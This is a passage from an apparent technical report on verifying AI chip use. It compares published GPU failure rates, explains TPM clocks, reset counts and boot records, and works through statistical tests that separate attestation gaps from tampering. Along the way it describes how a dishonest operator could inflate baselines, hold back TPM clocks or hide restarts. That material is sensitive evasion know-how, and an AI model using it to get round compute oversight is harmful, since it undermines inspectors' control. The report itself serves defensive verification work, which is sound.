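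Two other figures show how much a failure rate depends on what the source counts. In its *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese phone maker vivo says it cut its cluster's daily failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but does not define the rate. If it means the share of servers that fail each day, the average server failed once every 50 days before the cut and once every 1,000 days after it. IBM's figure, which *ReviveMoE* cites, is the share of servers with a hardware failure in a month.

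| Cluster | What the source counts | Published figure | Events per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Critical errors in the log | One per 154 server-hours | 156 |
| Delta, A100, without memory management errors | Critical errors in the log | One per 382 server-hours | 63 |
| Delta, H100 | Critical errors in the log | One per 292 server-hours | 82 |
| Delta, H100, without memory management errors | Critical errors in the log | One per 6,300 server-hours | 4 |
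| SIGMA, early months | System disruptions | 5.5 a day on more than 1,600 accelerators | Up to 28, if each server has eight accelerators |
| vivo | "Failure rate", undefined | 2%, later 0.1% a day | 20, later 1, if it is a share of servers |
| IBM | Servers with a hardware failure | 2–5% a month | 0.7–1.7 |
| Meta, 2026 | Interruptions of a training job | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 |

The highest rate in the last column is more than 200 times the lowest, but much of that spread comes from how failures are counted. Hardware caused 78 per cent of Meta's interruptions, or about 1.8 per 1,000 servers per day, which is close to the top of IBM's range. Delta's H100 rate falls from 82 to 4 when one type of error is left out. Most Delta servers also have four GPUs, while Meta's have eight. An inspector should check what a published rate counts before using it. The remaining differences between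 vivo's first and last figures, or between SIGMA's early rate and Meta's, are still large enough to matter.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators, and operators who cannot buy NVIDIA's chips are likely to use it. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) ran two large AI models on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Under sustained load, faults inside the chips repeatedly crashed the service. A monitoring program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after each crash. Starting the service took several minutes.

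The study gives no failure rate, and a single server could not provide a reliable one, but it shows how hard faults can be to explain. The faults appeared as numeric codes, mainly 507015 and 507035, with messages about an invalid memory address. Yu could rarely find the cause from the logs. Another recurring message could mean either that a process had hung or that it was busy with a long calculation. If an inspector demanded a root cause for every incident, an honest Ascend operator often could not give one.

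According to *ReviveMoE*, Huawei's monitoring software logs the time, type and severity of each fault. Severity runs from L1, which needs no action, to L6, which leads to complete isolation of the chip. The paper describes a recovery system that lets a service continue without the failed chip, which cut the interruption on an 80-chip service from 83 seconds to 10. The failed chip may never rejoin the service, so a ten-second interruption in the operator's service log could correspond to a permanent gap in the chip's attestations.

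### Causes of the differences

Chip generation and software explain much of the contrast within Delta, and age explains some of the rest. During Delta's testing phase, the A100s had a critical error somewhere in the system every 0.15 hours, compared with every 1.4 hours in regular operation. Failures are expected to follow a "bathtub curve", with many at first, fewer for a long period, and then more as parts wear out. Delta's records show the early fall but no clear trend afterwards.

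Heat and position can make chips fail in clusters. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, modelled seven years of GPU failures on Titan, a supercomputer with 200 cabinets in a grid of 8 rows and 25 columns. Cooling came from the bottom of each cabinet, so they expected GPUs near the top to run hotter and fail more often. They also expected neighbouring cabinets to have similar failure patterns because those cabinets share room air. A cluster of missing attestations in one corner of a hall may therefore come from a cooling problem, and temperature records could support that explanation.

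A bad manufacturing batch could produce a similar cluster if the operator installed the whole batch in one area. The Titan model's explanatory variables include a GPU's position but not its batch, so an inspector would need serial numbers and delivery records to distinguish the two explanations.

Replacement rates also differ widely between Titan and Delta. Titan had 19,200 GPU positions, at 96 per cabinet, but its records cover more than 30,000 GPUs. At least 10,800 of those must have been replacements, or about 8 per cent of positions a year. Delta replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days, which is 0.4 and 0.8 per cent a year. A replaced chip never attests again, so a site like Titan would have 10 to 20 times as many permanent gaps per GPU position as one like Delta.

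Power problems usually affect many servers at once. Cui and colleagues count eight outages of the whole Delta system in about two and a half years, one of which followed power fluctuations caused by a tornado. Network problems caused three of the others, file system problems two and maintenance two. None came from a GPU failure, so an inspector whose baseline included only GPU errors would miss all eight. Sites with unreliable electricity should have more power-related outages, which the electricity supplier's records could confirm.

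Chips also seem to fail more often under heavier use, judging by the demanding benchmarks that coincided with Delta's processor errors and the sustained load on Yu's server. On Titan, Clark and colleagues expected GPUs that often run the same jobs to have similar lifetimes. An operator who moves from light research work to a large training run may therefore have more attestation gaps without doing anything wrong. Differences in workload also make Delta's comparison of H100s with A100s less fair, since the H100s were in use only about 20 per cent of the time early on, compared with 51 per cent for the A100s.

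Maintenance affects both how often failures occur and how long they last. During Delta's testing phase, one GPU produced memory errors for 17 days because no monitoring system alerted staff to reset it. Repairs by an outside company can take much longer than work by the operator's own staff. The SIGMA team could return a server to use in about five hours, assuming a replacement was immediately available, but in practice the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule was the main bottleneck. An operator under export controls might have no authorised repair service or legal source of spare parts, so its attestation gaps could last much longer even if its chips failed at the normal rate.

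Finally, a few "lemon" servers or chips can account for most failures. In Cui and colleagues' data, which include the testing phase, a single GPU caused 99 per cent of the 38,905 memory errors that the hardware failed to contain. Excluding the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the mean time between errors from 67 to 190 server-hours. vivo found that servers that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs.

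### Blackwell racks

Most of these rates are for chips too old for NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence to attest. Lablup's Blackwell figures come from only 17 events in ordinary eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's larger Blackwell systems, such as the GB200 NVL72, connect 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that they can work almost as a single unit.

Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, expect Blackwell racks to fail more often than the H100 servers that trained Llama 3, because the racks contain more memory and many more cables. This expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, so an inspector at a site with these racks would have to start with a wide range of plausible failure rates and narrow it as data arrived.

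The racks could also change the pattern of gaps. In a simulated cluster of 32,000 GPUs working in groups of 64, the failure of 0.1 per cent of the GPUs made about 6 per cent unavailable for training, because each failure stopped a whole group. Most of the affected GPUs would still be healthy and could attest. Arfeen and colleagues propose giving them lower-priority jobs until the repair. Like Lablup's small jobs on suspect servers, these jobs could look like diversion unless the operator declared them.

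### Why a single threshold and a site's own history both fail

If an inspector applied one threshold everywhere, it would either flag honest sites with high failure rates or let operators with low failure rates hide deliberate gaps. Consider two honest sites with 10,000 chips each, and suppose that every interruption causes one gap. The first site would have about 3 gaps a day at Meta's 2026 rate, and the second would have up to 35 at SIGMA's early rate. A threshold of 8 a day would rarely flag the first site but would flag the second almost every day. Raising the threshold enough to spare the second site would let the first site's operator add about 30 deliberate gaps a day without crossing it.

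A threshold based on each site's own history avoids this unfairness, but it allows more failures later if the operator's early failure rate is high, whether those early failures are real or faked. The operator could switch off attestation on working chips during the first months, or keep chips it knows are faulty in service and remove them later. In the data of Cui and colleagues, removing the worst GPUs would have cut errors from about 74 a day to 26. An operator who did so after the inspector had set the baseline could have nearly 50 extra errors a day without exceeding it.

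Honest improvement has the same effect. If an inspector had fixed SIGMA's baseline in March 2025, when 14 per cent of accelerators were unavailable, the operator could have withdrawn another 240 or so of its 2,075 accelerators in July without exceeding it. Lowering the baseline whenever a site improves would close this loophole, but would also give the operator a reason not to improve, or to hide improvements.

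### Protecting the baseline

One remedy is to pool failure data from many sites with the same kind of chip. The inspector can then set each site's baseline between the pooled rate and the site's own, a standard statistical method called shrinkage:

baseline = (k × p + x) ÷ (k + T)

Here p is the pooled rate, x is the number of failures at the site, T is the number of server-days observed there, and k is the weight given to the pool, also in server-days. Suppose the pooled rate is 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and the operator of a 1,000-server site reports 180 failures in 30 days, a rate of 6. If k equals T, which is 30,000 server-days, the baseline is (69 + 180) ÷ 60,000, or 4.15 per 1,000 servers per day. If the site's true rate was 2.3, the false reports raise its baseline by 1.85, half as much as they would if the baseline used only the site's own history.

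But an honest operator whose true rate is 6 gets the same baseline and will exceed it most months. The pool also works only if every site counts failures the same way, and published sources count them differently. Operators may refuse to share data that reveals the quality of their hardware, and a company or state that runs many of the sites could inflate the pooled failure rate.

A second remedy is for the inspector to compare the site with others that have the same chip, server model, age and type of work, over the same period. This accounts for a faulty driver update better than historical data does, because the update should raise the rate at all of the sites together. Good matches may be hard to find, since even Meta's twin clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, had very different failure rates. An operator that also controls the comparison sites can manipulate their rates too.

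A supervised trial period would make it harder for an operator to invent failures. Inspectors would watch the site for a month or more, examine chips that stopped attesting and record the serial numbers of replaced chips. A site with 1,000 servers and 2.3 failures a day would have about 69 failures in 30 days. If the failures were independent, the random error in the measured rate would be about 12 per cent (√69 ÷ 69 ≈ 0.12).

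The larger problem is that the trial month may not resemble later ones. On Meta's RSC-1, the monthly failure rate varied sevenfold over a year. A trial that included Delta's testing phase would have produced a baseline about ten times too high. An operator could also inflate the baseline by overworking or overheating the chips during the trial, which would cause real failures. Inspectors should therefore start the trial after initial testing ends, record temperatures and workloads, and repeat the measurement when the chips, drivers or type of work change.

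Each remedy is stronger if a failure counts towards the baseline only when someone other than the operator can confirm it, for example through a repair ticket from the supplier or a returned chip. SIGMA's software opened a ticket with the cloud provider's hardware team whenever it found a fault that needed physical repair. That team and SIGMA's both belonged to Microsoft, so an inspector would want a supplier with less reason to help the operator. Short faults that disappear after a reset leave no ticket or broken part, and would need a separate baseline based on the supervised trial.

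Lemon servers also need separate treatment. Excluding them from the baseline stops an operator from removing them later and keeping the extra allowance for missing attestations. But if the inspector also ignored attestations missing from these servers, the operator could use them secretly. The inspector could instead require the operator to repair them by a deadline or switch them off under seal, and limit how many a site may have at once.

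## A server that restarts: what boot records, counters and clocks can show

Suppose a server with eight GPUs attests every five minutes. Its 01:00 report is normal, but no more arrive until 07:00, when the server passes a fresh challenge. The operator says the power failed. The operator's logs are weak evidence because staff can edit them, but the server also has records that are much harder to rewrite: hashes of the software it loaded when it started, a count of its restarts, and a clock that runs only while it has power. By comparing these records from before and after the gap, an inspector can often work out how long the server was on and how many times it restarted.

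### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops unapproved firmware from running. At each stage of start-up, the machine checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next piece of firmware and halts if the signature is missing or wrong. A signature check alone would let in an old version with a known security flaw, because the manufacturer signed that version too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual defence, rollback protection. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run in a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up.

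Measured boot records what loads but doesn't block any of it. Each stage hashes the next piece and adds the hash to a protected register, by the rule R_new = H(R_old, m) given earlier. On a server, these registers are usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), typically a small security chip on the mainboard. Every addition to a register also creates an entry in an event log, according to Gentoo Wiki's *Trusted Platform Module*. The log is ordinary data that the operator could alter, so the inspector has to check it against the registers.

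To do this, the inspector asks the TPM for a quote, a signed message that contains a summary of the registers, the inspector's nonce and some clock data. Suppose the log lists the firmware, the boot loader and the core of the operating system, with hashes m₁, m₂ and m₃. The inspector starts from the register's initial value R₀ and repeats the calculation:

R = H(H(H(R₀, m₁), m₂), m₃)

If R matches the quote, the log lists everything the server measured, in the right order. If the operator had deleted an entry or changed a hash, R would not match. The inspector then compares each hash with the reference values for approved software.

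Even a correct log can be incomplete. No earlier stage measures the first piece of firmware, so malicious firmware could hide its own properties, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND. The paper suggests physically examining the memory that holds this firmware. The log also omits programs that start after the boot unless the operating system continues the measurements.

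The most important limit for a six-hour gap is that the registers return to their initial values at every restart. If the server started other software at 02:00 and the approved software at 06:55, its log at 07:00 would show nothing wrong. The inspector needs a count of restarts to notice the earlier session.

### The clock data in a TPM quote

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) requires every signed TPM report to include four values about time and restarts. The definitions below follow that edition, though the latest is version 185 of March 2026, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page.

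- **Clock** is the time for which the TPM has had power since someone last cleared it, in milliseconds.
- **Reset count** is the number of full restarts, in which the TPM lost its previous state.
- **Restart count** covers lesser interruptions, mainly returns from sleep or hibernation. It goes back to zero at each full restart.
- **Safe** is "yes" if the TPM can be sure that it has never reported a higher Clock value than the present one.

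The TPM keeps Clock in working memory and saves a copy to permanent memory at intervals. A sudden power loss erases the time counted since the last save, which is why the TPM needs the safe flag.

| Value | After an orderly shutdown | After a sudden power loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Continues from roughly where it stopped | Goes back to the last saved value |
| Reset count | Rises by one | Rises by one |
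| Restart count | Zero | Zero |
| Safe | Yes | No, until the TPM next saves Clock |

The reset count therefore can't distinguish a planned shutdown from a power cut, but the safe flag can for a short time. In the TPM reference code published with Android's source, the flag becomes "no" when the TPM starts after a disorderly shutdown and "yes" again at the next save. A server should produce a quote automatically as soon as it starts, because an inspector who asks an hour later will have missed the evidence.

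Software can set Clock forward but never back. The Trusted Computing Group expects well-managed sites to set it forward at start-up, so that it stays close to real time. After a genuine six-hour power cut, Clock at such a site would have advanced by six hours, as if the server had stayed on. An inspector who wants to use Clock to measure powered time would have to forbid these adjustments.

An operator could also try to hold Clock back. The 2019 specification describes doing this by switching the machine on briefly and cutting its power before the TPM saves Clock, so that the same values repeat. But every repetition adds one to the reset count. If the TPM saves Clock every four minutes, concealing six hours of use would take at least 90 restarts, and no session could last longer than four minutes.

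Clearing the TPM sets the reset count back to zero, but it also makes the usual signing keys unusable, so the inspector would see the old key disappear. For some signing keys, the TPM adds a constant to each of the two counts to hide their true values and protect the owner's privacy. The inspector needs only the change in each count between two quotes, which is still correct if the same key signed both.

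### Uptime, boot count and boot seed

A TPM records the restarts of the host computer, and a GPU inside the host can restart separately. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, sets out a format that any device can use to report on itself. Three of its claims concern restarts:

- **Uptime** is the number of seconds since the device last booted.
- **Boot count** is the number of times the device has booted. It needs storage that survives a power loss.
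- **Boot seed** is a value that the device creates at each boot, so that a reader can tell reports from different boot sessions apart.

If the boot seed is the same before and after a gap, the device did not restart. A new seed means it restarted at least once. The increase in the boot count gives the number of restarts, and uptime gives the time of the last one. For example, if a GPU's boot count goes from 17 to 18 and its uptime at 07:00 is 5,400 seconds, it restarted once, at 05:30. A device without permanent storage could still report a boot seed, but it could not keep a count across restarts, so one restart would look the same as ten.

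A server's report can contain a separate section for each GPU. The standard specifies that these sections inherit nothing from the rest of the report, so the host's uptime doesn't show how long a GPU has been running. The report can also include a claim about debug status, which covers diagnostic tools that could let someone inspect or change a running program. "Disabled" means only that the tools are off now, while "disabled since boot" also rules out their use earlier in the session.

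All these claims are optional, and users of the standard agree on a profile that fixes the choices for a particular purpose. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has written one so that devices from different vendors report in the same way. An inspector would need a profile that makes boot count, boot seed and uptime compulsory for every GPU.

### Three explanations for the same six hours

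The numbers in this example are invented. At 01:00 the server's Clock reads 120,000 minutes and its reset count is 41. The TPM saves Clock every four minutes, and the rules forbid setting it forward. The host also reports its uptime and boot seed. At 07:00 the inspector might find any of these sets of values:

| Value | At 01:00 | Power failure | Blocked reports | Undeclared restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
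| Clock, in minutes | 120,000 | 120,002 | 120,360 | 120,240 |
| Reset count | 41 | 42 | 41 | 44 |
| Safe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Host uptime | 500 hours | 2 minutes | 506 hours | 2 minutes |
| Host boot seed | Original | New | Original | New |

**Power failure.** The power fails at 01:03 and returns at 06:58. Clock goes back to its last saved value, 120,000, and has run for two minutes when the inspector's challenge arrives. Because there was only one restart, Clock can have lost at most one four-minute interval. The host therefore had power for less than six minutes of the six hours, which rules out a long hidden job on this host. The current session's log covers everything since the power came back.

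The values do not show why the power failed. Pulling out the plug would produce the same values, so the inspector should check whether other servers on the same circuit also stopped. The values also do not show where the GPUs were while the server was off. Someone could have moved all eight to another host at 01:05 and returned them before 06:58 without leaving any sign in this host's TPM. The GPUs' own boot counts would reveal the move, because each would have risen by at least two instead of one.

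**Blocked reports.** The clock has advanced by the full 360 minutes, and the reset count, restart count and boot seed have not changed. These readings rule out a power failure at the server, a crash that rebooted it, and a restart into other software and back. The operator's explanation is therefore false for this machine, but it may be an honest mistake, because a power failure at a network switch would block the reports while the server kept running.

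The values cannot show whether the gap came from a broken switch or a deliberate block, or what the GPUs computed. Measured boot recorded the software that loaded at startup, 500 hours before the gap, and under presence attestation the operator could have started any job since then. If the server kept signing reports during the outage and stored them, the operator could deliver them later to remove some of the doubt. These reports would lack fresh nonces, but the Clock value in each would show the order in which the TPM signed them.

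**Undeclared restarts.** The operator's log lists one restart, at 06:58, but the reset count has risen by three, so the log is incomplete. The Clock value shows that the host had power for at least 240 minutes, two of them in the current session. This rules out a six-hour power cut.

Several ordinary events could have the same effect. The server may have crashed and restarted repeatedly, a firmware update may have needed several restarts, or a technician may have been testing parts. The operator may also have run unapproved software for most of the four hours. The counter records restarts, but not their causes or the software that ran in sessions for which no measurements survive.

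Taking a quote at every boot would close much of this gap. The server would save the quotes with reset counts 42, 43 and 44, together with their event logs, and send them when the connection returned. The operator could not produce quote 43 once the count had moved to 44, because the TPM signs only its current count. If a quote were missing, the operator would have to explain what happened in that particular session. The server may have crashed before it could sign a quote, but a session that lasted for hours should have left one.

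Some counters also jump for innocent reasons. The 2019 TPM specification lets users define a counter that the TPM keeps in working memory and saves to permanent memory only occasionally, to reduce wear. After a sudden power loss, the TPM sets this counter to the highest value it could have reached, so that it never goes backwards. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, converted to decimal, a single power loss raises the counter by 3,166, from 95,137 to 98,303. The reset count does not behave this way, but a counter that a site has set up to number its jobs or reports might. An inspector should ask for the other type of counter, which the TPM saves to permanent memory every time it increases.

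### What current AI chips record

An inspector who relies on an NVIDIA GPU's signed reports has to trust NVIDIA's keys, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. The H100 also has secure boot. According to NVIDIA's product brief, which Petrie quotes, a separate security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start, with rollback protection.

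NVIDIA's published list of attestation claims includes no boot count, uptime or boot seed, so evidence about restarts comes mainly from the host's TPM, if the server has one. After the six-hour gap, the GPU's report can't show whether the chip stayed in this host or how often it restarted. The host's reset count would not include resets of individual GPUs either.

A GPU could probably count its own restarts, though not for long. Rollback protection requires permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. In many chips this is a set of eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. Petrie suggests that perhaps tens or hundreds of bits are unused. If each restart burns one fuse, 100 fuses would last almost two years for a chip that restarts weekly.

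Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs reboots one of 12 groups after each failure. If that fully resets every chip in the group, the fuses would run out far sooner. With about 29 interruptions a day, each chip would restart about 2.4 times a day and use up 100 fuses in six weeks. A useful restart counter would need rewritable secure memory, like the TPM's.

### Licences as a record of restarts

Petrie's paper describes an offline licensing scheme in which an AI chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The scheme was meant to have a first version in about three months and to be deployed by firmware update within a year. Each numbered licence names one chip and permits a fixed count of clock cycles. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

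When the chip starts, it looks for an unused licence, checks the regulator's signature and records the licence number. It then counts down as it runs and halts at zero unless it finds another licence. It accepts only licence numbers higher than any it has used, so the operator can't use a licence twice.

In this basic version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. Each restart therefore uses up a licence, which gives the regulator a rough record of restarts. If the operator reported one restart but the chip needed three new licences after the six-hour gap, that would raise the same question as the reset count of 44.

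A dishonest operator could also exploit this loss. At 2.4 restarts a day, an honest operator's chip would need about 16 times as many licences as one that never restarted. If the regulator replaces lost licences on request, an operator who invents a restart gains almost a week of extra running time. Petrie's remedy for stockpiling, a signed report from the chip showing which licences it has used, would expose most of this cheating, because the licence for the invented restart would still be unused.

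For chips without secure memory, Petrie proposes that the chip create a request containing random data at every boot and wait for the regulator to sign it. Every restart would then be recorded, as long as the chip's firmware was intact. This would place a serious burden on honest operators, since a network fault could keep a repaired server idle.

Later work has made these components look harder to build. O'Gara and colleagues treat monotonic counters, secure meters and real-time clocks as separate parts that a chip would need, and call for tamper resistance that can withstand attackers with a state's resources. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI chips have no section reserved for security functions. NVIDIA's GPUs rely on the GPU System Processor, which was the weak point of Delta's A100s. A restart counter that depended on this processor could fail with it.

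Baker and colleagues also outline a licensing scheme that gives the inspector information but no power to switch chips off. A few of the operator's own chips would approve the licences, and the inspector would monitor all communication with those chips. This would suit a case where the inspector wants a record of restarts and the operator fears sabotage.

### Proving continuous operation

A restart record is useful after something has gone wrong. Baker and colleagues also list four main ways an operator could show that approved firmware was present the whole time.

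The simplest option is a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off. Many machines let their owners disable it. If they couldn't, any session during a gap in attestations would have used signed firmware, even if nobody recorded the session. Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers have tried this before and left flaws that attackers could exploit. The update also wouldn't limit which jobs the signed firmware can run.

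One proposal for future chips is a secure hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If the counter had not moved during the six hours, the inspector could rule out unapproved firmware without knowing how many times the server had restarted. The counter would have to be large, because at 1.7 billion cycles a second a 32-bit counter returns to zero every two and a half seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last more than 300 years. It would also have to keep most of its count when power is suddenly lost.

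Randomly timed queries could work with existing attestation if the inspector requires the chip to answer each one faster than anyone could restart it with its approved firmware. If queries arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, an operator who switches to other firmware for d hours avoids all of them with probability e^(−λd). At one query an hour, a six-hour switch has a 0.25 per cent chance of going unnoticed, but a ten-minute switch has an 85 per cent chance. At 12 queries an hour, the chance for a ten-minute switch falls to 13.5 per cent.

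Querying chips at random times makes short absences harder to hide, but a missed query doesn't show why a chip failed to respond. Random queries may also be impossible at sites that keep their chips disconnected from outside networks for security.

Power meters and other sensors outside the chip provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's firmware. Suppose the server uses 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle. Over the six hours, a meter would record about 48 kilowatt-hours if the GPUs worked throughout, 12 if they sat idle, and almost nothing if the power was off. This would help most with the blocked reports, where the TPM shows that the server was on but not whether it was busy. The inspector couldn't use the meter to tell the declared training run from a secret one, and would have to seal the meter and make sure it covered every power cable.

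Baker and colleagues add a cheaper test for unbroken power. At start-up, the inspector sends the chip a password, which the chip keeps only in working memory. If the chip can return the password later, it has not lost power since. An honest operator whose server crashed would lose the password too, so the test can clear an operator after a network fault but can't show whether a restart was deliberate.

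### Replaced boards and physical fingerprints

All these records belong to particular pieces of hardware. If staff replace the server's mainboard, they usually replace the TPM with it, and the new TPM has its own keys, Clock and counts. The eight GPUs keep their identities, so the inspector should see the same GPUs in an unfamiliar host after an honest mainboard repair. After a GPU replacement, only that GPU should be unfamiliar. If the TPM and all eight GPUs change at once, the operator may have swapped the whole server, and the inspector would need to find the old one.

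A repair shop will probably switch a part on several times for testing, so when the part returns, its reset count and Clock will show sessions that the site's own log does not contain. The shop's test records could explain them. The Trusted Computing Group recommends checking serial numbers to confirm that a customer's work is running on the promised machine, and an inspector could use the same check to match a returned part to its repair ticket.

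Everything so far assumes that nobody has extracted or copied the signing keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to recognise a GPU without those keys. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already shown that a website could tell otherwise identical devices apart by differences in speed between the processing units in each GPU.

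Tee and Happel's test makes the processing units of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. Their order of arrival varies from chip to chip, and thousands of these results can form a fingerprint. The inspector supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. Before the chips are sold, someone records their fingerprints for many seeds. The inspector later picks a seed that nobody has used, so an operator can't replay an old answer.

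They tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with ten runs per seed and two seeds on each GPU, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered fingerprints and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified it every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

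These results are promising for small groups of chips. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 1.2 per cent error rate would mean about 120 honest chips were misidentified, and the true number would probably be higher because each chip would have thousands of possible matches instead of 24. More runs per chip might correct this.

A small speedup could defeat the check if the inspector also uses the reply time to verify the chip's location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for light to travel to a point more than 4,000 kilometres away and back. The inspector could then confirm from the fingerprint which chip answered, but miss that the operator had moved it to another country.

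The biggest uncertainty for the server that went silent is whether a GPU's fingerprint stays the same after the chip loses power, travels or changes temperature, which Tee and Happel have not yet established. Until someone tests this, a matching fingerprint after the six-hour silence would be good evidence that the same GPU came back, but a mismatch could mean either that the chip was substituted or that it had cooled down.

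## A worked inspection of 100,000 chips: separating tampering from chance

Consider a hypothetical site with 12,500 servers of eight chips each, or 100,000 chips in all. Once a month, an inspector counts the gaps in the site's attestations and has to decide whether ordinary failures explain them. The failure rate comes from Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. For simplicity, suppose that each interruption causes exactly one gap, on one server. The expected number of gaps in 30 days is then:

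12,500 servers × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 30 days ≈ 862

This month the inspector counts 980. The main inputs to the example are mostly assumptions:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the site | 12,500 servers | Assumed |
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 | Measured at Meta |
| Gaps per interruption | 1 | Assumed; about a fifth of Meta's interruptions would probably cause none |
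| Gaps observed in the month | 980 | Assumed |
| Variation in the true rate from month to month | 20% | Assumed |
| Odds of tampering before any evidence | 1 to 1,000 | Assumed |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 100 | Assumed |

### Whether 980 gaps are too many

If gaps occur independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly n gaps when the mean is μ is:

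P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ ÷ n!

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √862, or about 29. The observed count of 980 is 118, or four standard deviations, above the mean. An honest site would have 980 or more gaps in about one month out of 20,000.

That result depends on the true rate staying the same. Heat, new software and heavier workloads all change it, as the records of Delta and SIGMA suggest. Suppose the true rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its average. This variation adds to the Poisson variation:

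variance = 862 + (0.2 × 862)² ≈ 30,600

The standard deviation is now 175, so 980 is only about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. An honest site would reach it in about one month in four.

Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows are overdispersed. The usual model for them is the negative binomial distribution, which results when the rate behind a Poisson count itself follows a gamma distribution. With mean μ, its variance is μ + αμ², where α is the square of the rate's relative standard deviation, here 0.2² = 0.04. *Bayesian inference* (2024) explains, for counts in astronomy, that this distribution lets the analyst set the mean and the spread separately. *Bayesian Model-based Generation of Synthetic Unbalanced Distribution Networks Incorporating Reliability Indices* (2026) applies it to power cuts, with a different average for each zone of the electricity network.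 An inspector could likewise use a different average for each hall of a data centre.

Ignoring even slight overdispersion produces false alarms. *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) reports simulations that applied tests assuming a Poisson distribution to counts containing no signal, with 100,000 trials at each level of overdispersion. False alarms began to increase when the variance was 10 per cent above the mean, and kept increasing up to the highest level simulated, 11 times the mean. At the hypothetical site, the variance is about 35 times the mean.

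Allowing for overdispersion makes the test much weaker. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent a month, the threshold is about 932 gaps under the Poisson model and about 1,320 under the negative binomial model. In an average month, the operator could add about 70 gaps before reaching the lower threshold and about 460 before reaching the higher one.

The assumed 20 per cent variation may also be too low. The 30-day failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues recorded on Meta's RSC-1 cluster peaked at about 2.7 times the overall average. With 20 per cent variation, that peak would be more than eight standard deviations above the mean. A figure nearer 50 per cent would fit RSC-1 better and would raise the threshold at the hypothetical site to nearly 2,200 gaps.

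The inspector can recover some of the lost sensitivity by finding what caused the peaks. The peaks on RSC-1 had identifiable causes. If the inspector can confirm that 300 gaps came from one driver bug, the inspector can remove them from the count, and the remaining count should vary less. The inspector also needs many months of data to measure the variation, because the daily counts within a single month could fit a Poisson distribution even if the rate changed a lot between months.

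### Testing every server every day

A site-wide total can hide a few very suspicious servers, so an inspector might test each server separately. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, testing 12,500 servers daily would flag 12 or 13 honest ones a day, or about 375 a month.

Limiting the whole site to one false alarm a month would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 375,000 for each daily test. One rule that meets this limit is to flag any server with two separate gaps on the same day. A server has a 0.23 per cent chance of a gap on a given day, so if gaps are independent, the chance of two is about 0.0023² ÷ 2, or 2.6 in a million.

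But repeated failures of the same server are far more common than that. The seven servers that Salpekar and colleagues blamed for numerical errors and silent data corruption averaged more than five interruptions each. If interruptions hit servers at random, only about one server in a million would have had five or more over the same period. An inspector who flags repeated gaps will therefore mostly find lemon servers, though the rule is useful for deciding which servers to examine.

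### The cumulative sum test for slow drift

An operator might add only a few gaps a day, too few for any daily count to look unusual. The cumulative sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Each day, the inspector updates a running total S:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − k)

Here x is the day's number of gaps and k is a reference value between the normal rate and the rate the inspector wants to detect. The site's normal rate is 28.75 gaps a day. For Poisson counts, the best k for detecting three extra gaps a day is about 30.2. If the first three days have 33, 27 and 38 gaps, S goes from 2.8 to 0 to 7.8. On an honest site, S keeps returning to zero, but after a lasting increase it tends to climb. The inspector raises an alarm when S passes a limit h.

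With h set at 44, standard approximations give about one false alarm every 1,000 days and an average of about 27 days to detect three extra gaps a day. A simple daily threshold of 47 gaps has a similar false alarm rate but would take about 150 days to detect the same increase. These average times to an alarm are called average run lengths. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when inspections continue indefinitely and both sides care less about the distant future, the average run lengths under legal and illegal behaviour are enough to judge a test.

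Overdispersion affects this test too. If the honest rate varies by 20 per cent, it will be at least 10 per cent above average in about three months out of ten, and the test will usually raise an alarm in those months. An alarm therefore shows that the rate has probably gone up, but not why. The last day on which S was zero is a good estimate of when the increase began, so the inspector can ask what happened at the site around that day, such as a driver update or the start of a new training run.

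### A scan test for clusters

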